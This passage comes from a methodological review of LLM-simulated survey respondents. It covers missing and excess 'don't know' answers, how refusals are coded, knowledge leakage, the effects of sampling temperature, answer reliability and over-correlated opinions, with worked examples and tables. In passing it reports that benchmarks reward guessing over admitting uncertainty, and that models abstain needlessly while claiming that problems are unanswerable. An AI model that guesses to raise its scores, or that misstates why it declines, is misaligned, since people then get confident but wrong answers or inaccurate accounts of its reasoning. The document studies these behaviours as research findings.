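A model that picks "don't know" may be reacting to being offered that option. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, using logic problems in which a conclusion is either true or false. In the current version of the study, when "Unknown" was added to the options, the main models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) chose it 34.5 percent of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points.

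The researchers then took the problems on which the models had chosen "Unknown" and asked them again without that option. The models got about 66 percent right, where guessing would give 50 percent. If they worked out a share *k* of the problems and guessed on the rest:

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66, which gives k = 0.32

The models could apparently solve about a third of the problems they had abstained on, so the prompt caused those abstentions. On the other two-thirds, "Unknown" may have been a fair answer.

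Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Cerulean", changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. Ling and colleagues conclude that the presence of the extra option triggers the abstention and that its meaning hardly matters. However, one model's explanation described "Cerulean" as a stand-in for uncertainty, so the word may have served as a "don't know" answer. The models also chose "Unknown" far more often on problems where it was the correct answer.

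Adding "Unknown" to questions with four possible answers had little effect, and the models chose it at most 7.4 percent of the time. Most of those questions tested knowledge rather than logic, which could explain part of the difference, but a set of four-answer logic problems gave similar results. In a separate comparison of model sizes, the larger instruction-trained models abstained less.

These problems have correct answers, and the uncertainty is the model's own, whereas "don't know" in a simulation should reflect what the described person thinks. Still, a poll question with two sides and a "don't know" option is very similar to the format that caused the most trouble. Researchers can test for this by asking the simulated people about an invented law and about a prominent issue such as abortion. If the don't-know rate is about the same for both, the models are probably choosing the option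 because it is offered.

Offering a no-opinion option may have little effect on the remaining answers. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added options such as "Skip" and "Prefer not to answer" to tests of social bias. Models used them, but the measured bias rarely changed by more than 5 points. How often a model abstained also did not predict well how biased its other answers were. This is another reason to report the opinion-holding rate separately from the conditional split.

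### Asking first whether the person has an opinion

Most simulations ask for the answer in one step. For example, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tells the model that it is a resident of Baltimore, gives it that person's profile and earlier survey answers, and asks only for a short, direct answer to each new question.

A two-step prompt copies the full filter from human surveys. The first prompt describes the person and asks whether they have thought enough about harbour fees to have an opinion. The second, used only if the answer is yes, asks which side they take. It should repeat the description and the first answer so that the model answers as the same person. Splitting the question this way lets the model answer "no opinion" without having to pick it from a list that also contains several substantive answers.

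No published study appears to have tested a prompt that allows "no opinion" against human don't-know rates. In the closest work, Bang and colleagues give each simulated person a level of political engagement before asking any questions. Engaged people then follow their party's positions, while unengaged ones form opinions issue by issue. But every simulated person still gives an opinion on every question, however low their engagement.

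Until someone tests the method, the arithmetic at least shows how to avoid some mistakes. For each person *i*, let *h*ᵢ be the probability from the first step that they have an opinion, and *p*ᵢ the probability from the second step that they favour the change. In a sample of *N* people:

Don't know = Σ (1 − hᵢ) / N  
Favour = Σ hᵢ pᵢ / N  
Support among those with an opinion = Σ hᵢ pᵢ / Σ hᵢ

Suppose that 250 of 1,000 simulated people live near the port. Each of the 250 has an 80 percent chance of holding an opinion and, if they hold one, a 75 percent chance of favouring the change. For each of the other 750, those chances are 40 percent and 50 percent.

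| Method | Favour | Oppose | Don't know | Support among those with an opinion (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the probabilities in both steps | 300 | 200 | 500 | 60 |
| Take the most likely answer in both steps | 250 | 0 | 750 | 100 |
| Skip the first step | 562.5 | 437.5 | 0 | 56 |

The second row has no opponents because everyone near the port has an opinion and takes the more likely side, while everyone else drops out. Drawing each answer at random in proportion to its probability would avoid this and give results close to those in the first row. The third row shows the model's results when the first step is missing and people without an opinion answer like their neighbours who have one.

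Because the filter is a yes/no question, a model that tends to answer "yes" will overstate how many people have an opinion. Offering "has an opinion" and "hasn't thought about it" as the answers instead, in both orders, should help show how strong this tendency is. The prompt should also ask about the person rather than the model's own knowledge, since a model can explain harbour fees in detail while playing someone who has never heard of them.

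The human benchmark should come from a full filter too, because listing "don't know" among the answers can produce a different rate of no-opinion answers, as it did in the Dutch panel.

### Sorting the outputs that contain no answer

Whatever the method, some outputs will contain no substantive answer. Many studies treat don't-know answers in role, model refusals and technical faults alike.

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) shows what can go wrong. It used a dataset in which researchers had asked a range of models almost every day in 2024 to predict how voters would rate the presidential candidates. The possible answers were "Favorable", "Unfavorable" and "Omit". The analysis left out models that refused to give percentages or whose output did not fit the format.

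For Kamala Harris, this removed claude-3-haiku, gemini-1.0-pro, gpt-4 and a Google search used for comparison. For Donald Trump, it removed the same ones except claude-3-haiku, which had refused only the question about Harris. The results for the two candidates therefore come from different sets of models.

All nine remaining models overestimated how favourably voters saw Harris. Parikh and colleagues warn that models that give a number may also be more overconfident, in which case their average error doesn't represent models in general. They list the excluded models and argue that non-response is itself a result.

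A second problem is that "Omit" doesn't distinguish between not having heard enough about the candidate and refusing to answer. When comparing with polls, the researchers matched the share of "Omit" answers to the combined share of people in these two groups. A model's "Omit" figure can't be split afterwards, so the prompt needs a separate answer for each.

Sorting works only if the researcher keeps every first output unedited. A program that reruns the prompt until it gets a valid answer, as in the study by Tjuatja and colleagues, replaces refusals with opinions. If missing data make a retry necessary, the researcher should keep both attempts in the file.

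The next step is to check whether the output is readable, meaning it clearly matches one listed answer or clearly declines to give one. If it declines, the stated reason usually shows whether the person being simulated or the model itself is declining.

| Example of an output | Code | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse has never thought about harbour fees | Don't know in role | Count as "don't know" |
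| The nurse prefers to keep her views private | Refusal in role | Compare with human refusals |
| An AI should not speculate about political views | Model refusal | Report separately |
| Two answers at once, or a sentence that breaks off | Unreadable | Retry once and report the number |
| Nothing at all | Empty | Keep separate unless the prompt gave it a meaning |

Empty outputs need their own code because how a researcher counts them can change a result. In one of Doudkin's runs, 131 of 324 lists of ticked answers came back empty, although the question offered "None of the above". Asking for probabilities outperformed asking for ticked answers by 4.7 points if he took an empty list to mean that nothing applied, by 1.6 points if he took it to mean "None of the above", and by 13.4 points if he dropped the empty lists. He kept this question out of his main results.

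A bare "I can't answer that", or the letter for a "don't know" option, doesn't show why the model abstained. Asking it to explain may not help much. In the study by Ling and colleagues, the models' stated reason for at least 94.6 percent of their needless abstentions was that the problem was unanswerable.

Comparing different simulated respondents and questions is more informative. If the model declines equally often when playing a port manager and a teenager with no interest in politics, the cause is probably the model itself. If the rate is high only for the teenager, the model is more likely to be answering "don't know" in role. Researchers can also give the same simulated respondents an equally obscure but harmless question. If abstention falls sharply, the model was probably avoiding the political subject. Two people should also independently code a sample of the free-text outputs, especially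 if a language model codes the rest.

Suppose that a simulation of 1,000 people returns 270 in favour, 180 against, 450 "don't know" and 100 model refusals. Leaving out the refusals gives 30, 20 and 50 percent, the same as the public in the harbour fee example. Counting them as "don't know" gives 27, 18 and 55 percent. Both calculations make an assumption about the 100 missing answers. Without such an assumption, support could be anywhere between 27 and 37 percent, and the don't-know rate anywhere between 45 and 55 percent.

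## Checking how often simulated respondents say "don't know"

After separating "don't know" answers given in role from model refusals and unreadable outputs, a researcher can compare how often they occur with the human figures. In the few published comparisons, simulated respondents say "don't know" much less often than people do. Nobody has fully explained why, and some of the usual explanations are guesses.

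### Comparing the rates question by question

How often people say "don't know" varies a lot between questions. In a 2025 poll by the survey company Verasight, about 3 percent of Americans chose "don't know" when asked about Donald Trump's performance as president. In Pew Research Center's survey of February 2026, 13 percent weren't sure what impact AI would have on society, and 33 percent weren't sure which country leads in AI. In Verasight's *2026 Predictions*, a survey of 2,000 US adults, 37 percent weren't sure who would win the Grammy award for album of the year.

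The table sets these rates against three invented simulations. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Question | People | Simulation D | Simulation E | Simulation F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's performance | 3 | 0 | 21.5 | 1 |
| AI's impact on society | 13 | 0 | 21.5 | 5 |
| Which country leads in AI | 33 | 0 | 21.5 | 13 |
| Album of the year | 37 | 0 | 21.5 | 15 |
| Average difference from people | – | −21.5 | 0 | −13 |
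| Average absolute error | – | 21.5 | 13.5 | 13 |

Simulation E has the right average but doesn't show which subjects people lack opinions on. Simulation F's rates are too low on every question but put the questions in the right order, so they could still help someone decide which questions need a "don't know" option. The average absolute error is nearly the same for both simulations. The rank correlation is 1 for Simulation F and can't be calculated for E, but it would also be 1 for a simulation that ordered the questions correctly with rates of only 0.1 to 0.4 percent. The safest course is to publish the rates for every question.

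In a random sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error is about 1 point for a "don't know" rate of 3 percent and 3 points for a rate of 37 percent. Running more simulated respondents makes the simulated rate more precise but no more accurate.

The human rate can also be too low if people consult a chatbot while they fill in a web survey. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions, chosen because the AI's advice on them was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. Access to the advice nearly eliminated "don't know" answers, and participants who had it were right about a third as often as those who didn't. Rewarding accuracy and penalising errors only partly reversed this. The questions had correct answers, so the effect on opinion questions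 may be smaller. For knowledge questions, it is worth asking participants whether they looked anything up.

### Comparing the rates by type of person

Even with the right rate on every question, a simulation can give the don't-know answers to the wrong people. Suppose half the public follows politics and half doesn't. Of those who follow it, 10 percent say "don't know" about the harbour fee, and 70 percent of the rest favour the change. Of those who don't, 40 percent say "don't know", and 40 percent of the rest are in favour. Overall, 25 percent say "don't know", and support among those with an opinion is:

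(0.45 × 70 + 0.30 × 40) / 0.75 = 58 percent

A simulation that gives both halves a don't-know rate of 25 percent gets the overall rate right. But engaged people then make up too small a share of those with an opinion, so support falls to 55 percent even though the split within each half is exactly right.

The researcher should therefore compare the rates within groups, starting with education, political interest and knowledge of the issue. The human survey needs to have measured these traits, even if the prompt leaves them out. Small groups make the comparison difficult, because a survey needs about 290 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between human rates of 20 and 30 percent.

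A fair baseline gives every group the overall don't-know rate. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, ran a similar test on survey answers in general. Three models answered as members of groups defined by traits such as education, income and race, and Ratto compared the results with ten US and Canadian surveys. The models' answers for each group were less accurate than the survey's average answer would have been. They were also less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work than for other people. Less educated people usually say "don't know" most often, so errors in that group are likely to matter for this check.

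Still, the groups most likely to lack an opinion vary by subject. On the Grammy question, 43 percent of White respondents weren't sure, compared with 18 percent of Black respondents. A simulation that gave disadvantaged groups more don't-know answers on every subject would reverse this difference.

If each simulated respondent is based on a real participant, the researcher can also check whether the same people say "don't know". Suppose 100 of 1,000 participants say it, and so do 100 of their simulated counterparts. Chance would produce about 10 matching pairs, so 12 matches would mean that the simulation gets the rate right but predicts who says "don't know" barely better than chance.

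### What the published tests found

Pew Research Center published the most prominent test in September 2026. Aaron Smith and colleagues tried to duplicate the results of high-quality opinion polls using "digital twins", simulated respondents based on profiles of people. They report that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups, in addition to making poor estimates and almost always giving an answer, as mentioned earlier.

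The synthetic respondents answered too many factual questions correctly, according to the Baltimore study described below, which cites Pew's result as a parallel to its own. This can happen because too few respondents were unsure or because too few were wrong, so a check on knowledge questions should list right, wrong and "not sure" answers separately.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* used an annual survey of Baltimore City and Baltimore County. The researchers simulated each of the 1,271 people in the 2025 survey by giving GPT-4.1 the person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. They registered the model's predictions in July 2026, before the next survey began, so GPT-4.1 could not have seen the results.

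One set of questions was about 11 named neighbourhoods. The simulation implied that 4 percent of residents knew nothing about one of them, Homeland. In the real survey, which 1,161 people answered, the figure was 56 percent, a difference too large for sampling error to explain.

The simulation also failed to predict which neighbourhoods were least known. Its figures had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the real ones, compared with 0.20 and 0.34 for two versions of GPT-4.1 with extra training on earlier survey data. With only 11 neighbourhoods, a correlation must be around 0.6 to be clearly different from zero, so none of these results is clear evidence of predictive ability, and the apparent improvement from extra training may be noise.

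Other predictions from the same simulation were good. It ranked 22 new survey questions by their average answer with a correlation of 0.71, compared with about 0.2 for two simple statistical predictions from the 2025 data. It ranked the neighbourhoods people would seriously consider living in with a correlation of 0.90.

The 0.71 doesn't show that the missing don't-know answers were harmless, because the researchers left out people who skipped or opted out of a question. The neighbourhood ranking is better evidence that they were harmless. People who know nothing about a place are unlikely to consider it seriously, yet the order held in a simulation where nearly everyone knew Homeland.

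If simulated respondents know about every option, their ranking of the options may not match the real population's. Suppose 80 percent of people know nothing about neighbourhood X, and 60 percent of the rest would consider it. For neighbourhood Y, 10 percent know nothing, and 30 percent of the rest would consider it. In the whole population, 12 percent would consider X and 27 percent would consider Y. A simulation in which everyone knows both places would return 60 and 30 percent and rank X first.

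Verasight's 2025 poll is a clearer test because the models could choose "don't know". The company interviewed 1,500 US adults that June and had several models answer as people with the same demographic and political traits. According to Futurism, the options for the question on Trump were four degrees of approval and disapproval, plus "don't know/not sure". The models' results were off by 4 to 23 points on Trump's approval and on which party people would vote for in Congress. Verasight, quoted by FlowingData, says even the best model almost never answered "don't know".

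At the human rate of about 3 percent, 1,500 simulated people should have given around 45 don't-know answers. They gave almost none, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Missing that 3 percent does little damage to a poll on Trump. The test shows that the fault exists, but it doesn't measure how large the fault would be on a subject most people ignore.

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with synthetic ones. Pew also surveys real people. Independent tests would therefore be useful, though the Baltimore researchers, who had hoped to find a use for simulations, reported the same kind of fault.

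Verasight's later test, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (2026), found far larger errors on low-profile questions, and newer models and live news did not help. Missing don't-know answers may contribute to these errors, but a model could also be wrong about the views of people who do have an opinion.

Morris and Leff's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* compared 2,000 US adults with a matched synthetic sample on questions that other researchers had submitted. For questions with several possible answers, Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* flags every option chosen by more than 5 percent of people but fewer than 1 percent of simulated respondents. The same rule works as a quick first check on "don't know". For Simulation D, it would flag every question in the table above except the one on Trump.

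### When the answers contain the model's own knowledge

A prompt can describe someone who knows little about a subject, but the model simulating that person may have been trained on a great deal of text about it. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the term "knowledge leakage" for cases where information unavailable to the described person affects the simulated answer.

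The test paired obscure real items with invented ones that had similar names, such as "psyllium husk" and "psyllyer humb". The items came from six areas, including food additives, household chemicals and brands. Five OpenAI and Google models rated them from 1 to 7 while playing people with little knowledge. If only the name and the person's general habits affected the rating, a real item and its invented counterpart should get about the same score.

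One version of the prompt included a statement that the person had never heard of the item. Two models were each asked 96 direct questions under this version, and none of their answers indicated knowledge of a real item. But across 88 pairs in which the real item had a favourable record, the real item still scored 0.32 points higher on average, with a 95 percent interval of 0.24 to 0.41. All five models showed this gap.

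For items with an unfavourable record, the gap between the real item and its twin averaged only 0.08 points because two opposite effects largely cancelled out. On scales about an item's documented hazard, the real item scored 0.36 points lower than its twin. On scales about a company or an organisation, the real one scored 0.44 points higher despite its bad record, perhaps because the model recognised the name.

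Lee and colleagues had no human ratings for comparison. People who have never heard of psyllium husk might also prefer it to "psyllyer humb" because it sounds more like a real product. The researchers tried to match the names closely but didn't fully succeed, so some of the 0.32 points may not reflect hidden knowledge.

Even so, the study shows why a correct don't-know rate isn't enough. If a simulated person says they have never heard of something and the prompt still asks for a rating, that rating may partly reflect information that the model has but the simulated person lacks. With a full filter, the researcher can stop after the "no" and skip the rating question.

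Describing someone as having little knowledge in general was less effective than naming the unknown item. With only the general description, the simulated people claimed to recognise 14.3 percent of the favourable real items and 4.9 percent of the unfavourable ones. They recognised none of the invented items, as expected, because Lee and colleagues had discarded any invented name that a model claimed to know. Judging whether 14.3 percent is too high would require a human survey on the same items.

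### Why the don't-know answers go missing

Most of these tests measure how wrong the answers are. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) argues that accuracy alone reveals too little about how a model produces a simulated answer. Researchers have tested the proposed explanations for missing "don't know" answers much less than they have tested whether those answers are missing.

The Baltimore researchers suggest that models are overconfident and may favour a substantive answer over admitting uncertainty. One possible reason is that developers reward answering. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026) reports that a research paper classed nine of ten widely used AI tests as giving no credit for "I don't know", so guessing on those tests can only help a model's score. This explanation is plausible, but the Baltimore study didn't test it. In the logic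 problems of Ling and colleagues, models readily chose "Unknown" when it was on the list, so a general reluctance to abstain can't be the full explanation.

Another possible explanation is that models learn from text written mostly by people with opinions. Someone who has never thought about a harbour fee doesn't post about it, so the training text contains many arguments about the fee and little indifference to it. This is conjecture. The training text also includes published polls that report how many people said "don't know", and a model may be able to recall such a figure even if it rarely gives that answer when simulating a respondent.

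The descriptions of people may also leave out relevant information. Age, sex and party don't reveal whether someone follows the news. Indirect evidence on whether fuller descriptions help is mixed. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* added voter turnout and an indicator of the person's attitudes to the descriptions, and switched to GPT-5. Accuracy did not reliably improve, and the simulation missed by 11.3 points on immigration. However, turnout is only a rough sign of political interest, and overall accuracy doesn't measure how often simulated respondents say "don't know".

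In Baltimore, 258 earlier answers per person didn't prevent the error on Homeland. But a person can answer hundreds of questions about their own street and commute without revealing which other neighbourhoods they have heard of. When Lee and colleagues stated the missing fact directly, the simulated respondents no longer claimed to know the item. So the right information can change the simulated answers, but a researcher who already knows which people have never heard of Homeland can count them without a simulation.

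Low-variance sampling is the easiest explanation to check by calculation. At temperature *T*, a model raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1:

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

Here *p*ᵢ is the original probability of answer *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives it. The Baltimore study used a temperature of 0.3. If each simulated person had a 3 percent chance of saying "don't know" to a question with five options, this setting would cut that chance to less than 1 in 1,000. A similar setting could therefore produce a result like Verasight's even if the model had no bias against "don't know".

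Temperature alone can't explain the Homeland result. If every simulated resident had a 56 percent chance of knowing nothing about the place, a temperature of 0.3 would have raised the share to 69 percent, because it favours the more likely answer. If a single token decided each answer, the 4 percent result implies that the probabilities before temperature was applied averaged at most 28 percent. Temperature may have made the error worse, but even without it the model would have missed at least half of the uninformed residents.

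Knowledge leakage fits the Homeland result better. GPT-4.1's training data presumably included text about the neighbourhood, and the simulated residents answered as if they had read it. This is still an inference, because Lee and colleagues didn't test neighbourhoods and the Baltimore researchers didn't test for leakage.

If a simulation produces too few don't-know answers, a researcher can test several of these explanations with little effort by changing one thing at a time.

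| Change | What it suggests if the rate moves close to the human one |
|---|---|
| Use temperature 1, or read the token probabilities | The sampling had removed the don't-know answers |
| Add each person's political interest and knowledge of the issue | The descriptions lacked information the model could use |
| Replace the chatbot with the base model it came from | The later training had suppressed the answer |
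| Ask what share of the public would say "don't know" | The model has the information but doesn't use it in role |

The rate of "don't know" answers should rise mainly on questions where people lack opinions. This matters most for a base model, whose answers can be close to random.

### Cases of too many don't-know answers

Models can also give non-answers too often. They chose "Unknown" on logic problems they could apparently solve, and in OpinionQA they chose "Refused" far more often than people did. But the models weren't playing a described person in either case.

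None of the tests of simulated respondents discussed here reports an excess of don't-know answers. This is only weak evidence that an excess is rare, because many simulations never offer the option and others drop those answers before scoring. An excess is easiest to spot on prominent subjects. If 15 percent of simulated Americans say they have no view of Trump's performance, that is too many for that question.

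Stereotypes could also lead a model to give too many "don't know" answers for some groups. Pew's twins exaggerated differences between groups, and a model might also exaggerate differences in how often groups say "don't know". Suppose a survey has equal numbers of graduates and non-graduates, of whom 10 and 30 percent say "don't know". If the simulated rates are 0 and 40 percent, the overall rate is still 20 percent, but each group's rate is off by 10 points.

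## Checking whether simulated respondents are as steady as people

A simulation can match the real don't-know rate and the real split among the other answers and still misrepresent the public. A 50–50 split on the harbour charge could come from two groups with firm opposing views or from respondents who answer at random. To find out which, the researcher has to ask the same respondents again, as in Converse's panel.

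### A formula for steadiness

Bang and colleagues calculate the test-retest reliability of simulated respondents on one question as:

Reliability = B / (B + W)

B is the variance of expected answers across respondents, and W is the average variance within respondents. A respondent's expected answer is their average answer over many repetitions. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, someone who says yes with probability *p* has an expected answer of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) across repetitions.

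All four publics in this table split 50 to 50:

| Public | B | W | Reliability | Same answer twice (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tosses a coin | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 50 |
| Half always say yes, half always say no | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 40 percent are fixed, 60 percent toss a coin | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 70 |
| Everyone has a view but gives the wrong answer 18.4 percent of the time | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 70 |

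In the third public, the fixed respondents have expected answers of 0 or 1. Each is 0.5 away from the average, so B is 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.10. The coin-tossers all have an expected answer of 0.5 and add nothing to B, but each has a variance of 0.25, so W is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15.

The last two publics, Models A and B from the earlier yes/no example, have the same reliability. Reliability measures how much randomness the answers contain but doesn't show whether only some of the respondents produce it.

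Bang and colleagues' comparisons include a method that uses no language model and draws each answer at random, in proportion to the overall share of people who gave it. This method reproduces those shares by design, but its reliability is 0.

If a model's probabilities are available, a researcher can calculate B and W directly. Otherwise, the researcher can ask each simulated respondent twice in separate sessions and correlate the answers. Either way, the temperature should be the one used in the simulation. The time between the human interviews also matters, since a model as steady as people in a two-year panel may be less steady than people asked ten days apart.

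Reliability can also mislead when nearly everyone gives the same answer. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, GPT-5-mini chose "quite interested" in politics for 89 percent of simulated Europeans. When the researchers repeated the question, 92 percent of pairs of answers were identical. Yet reliability was only 0.65, the lowest of the 15 questions tested, because answers varied so little between respondents. Publishing the share of identical answers next to the reliability avoids this confusion.

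### Some models waver and others hardly move

Bang and colleagues compared simulated Americans with people who had answered 14 policy questions twice, ten days apart. With the open model Qwen3.8-27B, simulated respondents described by demographic traits, party and ideology were 52 percent as reliable as the real people.

Researchers often try to make simulated respondents more varied by raising the temperature, adding a life story or telling the model that real people hold mixed views. With these and similar methods, Qwen's reliability was between 33 and 59 percent of the human level. Real people moved to the other side of the scale in 8.1 percent of cases, compared with 14.9 to 18.1 percent for the simulated ones. A company that used simulated respondents to track opinion would report about twice as much change as occurred.

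The other two models did not have this problem. Gemma-4-26B, also an open model, reached 98 percent of the human level with plain descriptions and stayed at 85 percent or more with most of the remedies. GPT-6.1-Sol's written answers were at least as steady as people's with every type of description. The problem therefore seems to lie mainly in the probabilities read from Qwen.

A larger comparison also found that most models are steady. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, used a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about their work and their attitudes to change. They had 31 models answer as the same 30 employees 20 times each. Reliability ranged from 0.52 to 0.93, with a median of 0.87. For 23 models, it was at least 0.78, the human figure the researchers took from published work. The comparison is only approximate, because that figure doesn't come from these employees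 and attitudes to one's own job may be steadier than opinions on policy.

In *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) recommend setting both a lower and an upper limit on how consistently simulated respondents answer, based on how consistently people do, so a simulated respondent who is steadier than people also fails. The upper limit matters for nonattitudes because a simulation with a reliability near 1 contains hardly anyone who wavers.

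### Opinions that fit together too well

A respondent can be steady on each question and still hold an unlikely combination of views, so Bang and colleagues also examined how answers to different questions go together. They used three US surveys and the same three models.

Simulated respondents' answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's answers. Two samples of real people differed by at most 8 percent on this measure, so chance can't explain the gap. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in simulated answers as in human ones. Within each party, simulated respondents were more alike than real ones. GPT-6.1-Sol was furthest from the human data on every measure, but it answered all of a respondent's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

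Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, found the same pattern in a wider test. They compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. A single underlying dimension explained much more of the variation in the simulated answers than in the human ones, and the models missed weaker patterns in people's answers. Controlling for the respondents' described traits weakened the correlations between answers far more in the models than in people, which suggests that much of the extra correlation in the simulated answers comes from the descriptions.

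*Answering the persona, not the person* directly measured how much the description affects the simulated answers. It gave two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, 31 facts about each of 14,000 real people from 28 European countries. The facts covered country, living situation and personal values. They explained 19 percent of the variance in people's own answers to 15 attitude questions. In the simulated answers, the same facts produced 3.2 times as much variance with Gemini and 2.4 times as much with GPT-5-mini.

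The models relied heavily on whichever fact was closest in meaning to the question. When GPT-5-mini was asked how responsible a person felt for reducing climate change, how much that person valued nature accounted for 62 percent of the predictable part of the answers. In the human data it accounted for 25 percent, and country was a better predictor.

Error in people's answers probably isn't the only reason they seem less predictable than simulated respondents. For error alone to explain the gap on a typical question, the reliability of the human answers would have to be about 0.22, which is lower than even the correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 that Converse saw as a sign of nonattitudes.

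The study also estimated how many independent patterns the 15 answers contained:

Effective dimensions = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

Each λ is the variance along one of the independent directions in the correlation matrix. The result is 15 if the answers are all unrelated and 1 if they all move together. It was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini.

The simulated respondents included almost no people with little interest in politics, who are often the most likely to lack an opinion. Of the real respondents, 20 percent said they were "not at all interested" in politics, compared with 0.1 percent of the simulated ones.

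Simulated respondents are also too consistent on subjects other than politics. In the Lithuanian survey, their answers to related questions agreed more closely than people's did in 79 percent of comparisons. The human data gave no clear evidence for seven chains of cause and effect, but the pooled simulated data gave statistically significant results for four of them, so an analyst using only the simulated data would have reported four false discoveries.

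Newer models haven't clearly improved on this. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), a follow-up with 47 models, compared successive releases in ten product lines. It scored each model on how well its answers reproduced the shares, correlations and other statistical patterns in human answers. In five lines, the newest release did worse than an earlier one by more than chance would explain, and it didn't do clearly better in any line. The score has limits, because a second sample of 100 real people scored below the best models.

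More favourable evidence comes from *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), which reports that on broad attitudes, several models recovered much of the ordering of age and education groups and real differences between countries. Such a simulation could help someone decide which groups to interview, even if it exaggerates how alike the members of each group are.

### Whether each real person has a counterpart

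*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* compares whole people instead of pairs of questions. It treats a respondent's answers to 100 questions as one point and measures the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one. The respondent coverage gap is:

Gap = D(person to nearest simulated respondent) / D(person to nearest other person)

D is the distance that 95 percent of people fall within. A gap of 1 means the simulated sample covers the public as well as another sample of real people would.

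| Source of the simulated answers | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model of shares and correlations | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn independently from the human shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, with their shares corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

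The last row shows that even after the researchers adjusted every question to match the human shares exactly, many real people still had no close counterpart among the simulated respondents. Some models produced only typical respondents, while others produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real person. The two statistical methods had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same people they used for scoring.

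The coverage gap doesn't measure how steady a simulated respondent's answers are. Independent draws covered the public better than the uncorrected models did, but a respondent made from such draws would give answers a week later that were unrelated to its first ones. A study that reports the coverage gap therefore still needs to retest its simulated respondents.

### Why raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem

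Qwen's answers were more orderly across issues than people's, and more random within each issue. Changing the temperature corrects one of these faults but makes the other worse. The table gives Bang and colleagues' results for Qwen relative to people, after they adjusted its answers to match the human shares within each party.

| Setting | Reliability | Correlation between unrelated issues |
|---|---|---|
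| People | 1 | 1 |
| Higher temperature | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| No change | 0.52 | 1.21 |
| Much lower temperature | 0.94 | 1.66 |

Random answers weaken correlations. If the randomness on two questions is unrelated, then:

Observed correlation = correlation of expected answers × √(ρ₁ × ρ₂)

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two questions. Suppose people's expected answers on two issues correlate at 0.25 and both reliabilities are 0.8. The observed correlation is then 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. A simulation whose expected answers correlate at 0.50, with both reliabilities at 0.4, also produces 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.20. The observed correlations match even though the simulation has twice the correlation between expected answers and half the reliability. A researcher who compared only the observed correlations would count the simulation as a success.

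The reliability formula shows why the two faults go together. When the prompt contains only a description, a simulated respondent's expected answer depends entirely on that description, so its reliability equals the share of variance that the description explains. In people, these two quantities differ. For example, a man's view of immigration may hold steady for years because of a neighbour or an old job that no survey profile mentions.

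If a model gave each described European the same range of answers found among similar people, the description would explain about 19 percent of the variance, as it does in the human data, and reliability would be only about 0.19. If people's true reliability is 0.7, the model can match it only if the description explains 70 percent of the variance. GPT-5-mini comes close to this second case. The 31 facts explained 73 percent of the variance in its answers, and its reliability was 0.83.

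A model given only the description therefore can't match people on both counts. Adding facts to the description helps only if they predict the answers. In the second Lithuanian study, a statistical model that used the profiles of real employees predicted individual answers just 1 percent better than the overall answer frequencies did.

Asking the model again doesn't recover the missing differences between people either. GPT-5-mini's variation from one run to the next was only 12 percent as large as the variation in human answers that the description left unexplained. Nor did it reflect stable differences between simulated respondents, since one that gave an unusual answer once would often return to the typical answer. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 also made little difference to the coverage gap, changing it by at most 0.033 in any model.

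A simulation lacks lasting differences between people who share the same description. Bang and colleagues propose a method intended to add them.

### Can a random answer stand in for a nonattitude?

If many people answer without having an opinion, some randomness in a simulation might be realistic, depending on why people's answers are unstable.

According to Converse, people without an opinion answer at random, so a model's random answers can fairly represent a lack of opinion if they come from the simulated respondents who stand for people without one. Qwen's low reliability would not be evidence of this if every simulated person's answers varied a little.

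Researchers can check this much more easily in a simulation than in a panel, because they can ask a simulated respondent the same question 20 times without fatigue or memory of earlier answers affecting the results. Two publics in the first table have a reliability of 0.4. In the one with coin-tossers, 40 percent of respondents would give the same answer all 20 times, and most of the others would split their answers fairly evenly. In the one where everyone has a view, nearly all respondents would split their answers about 16 to 4.

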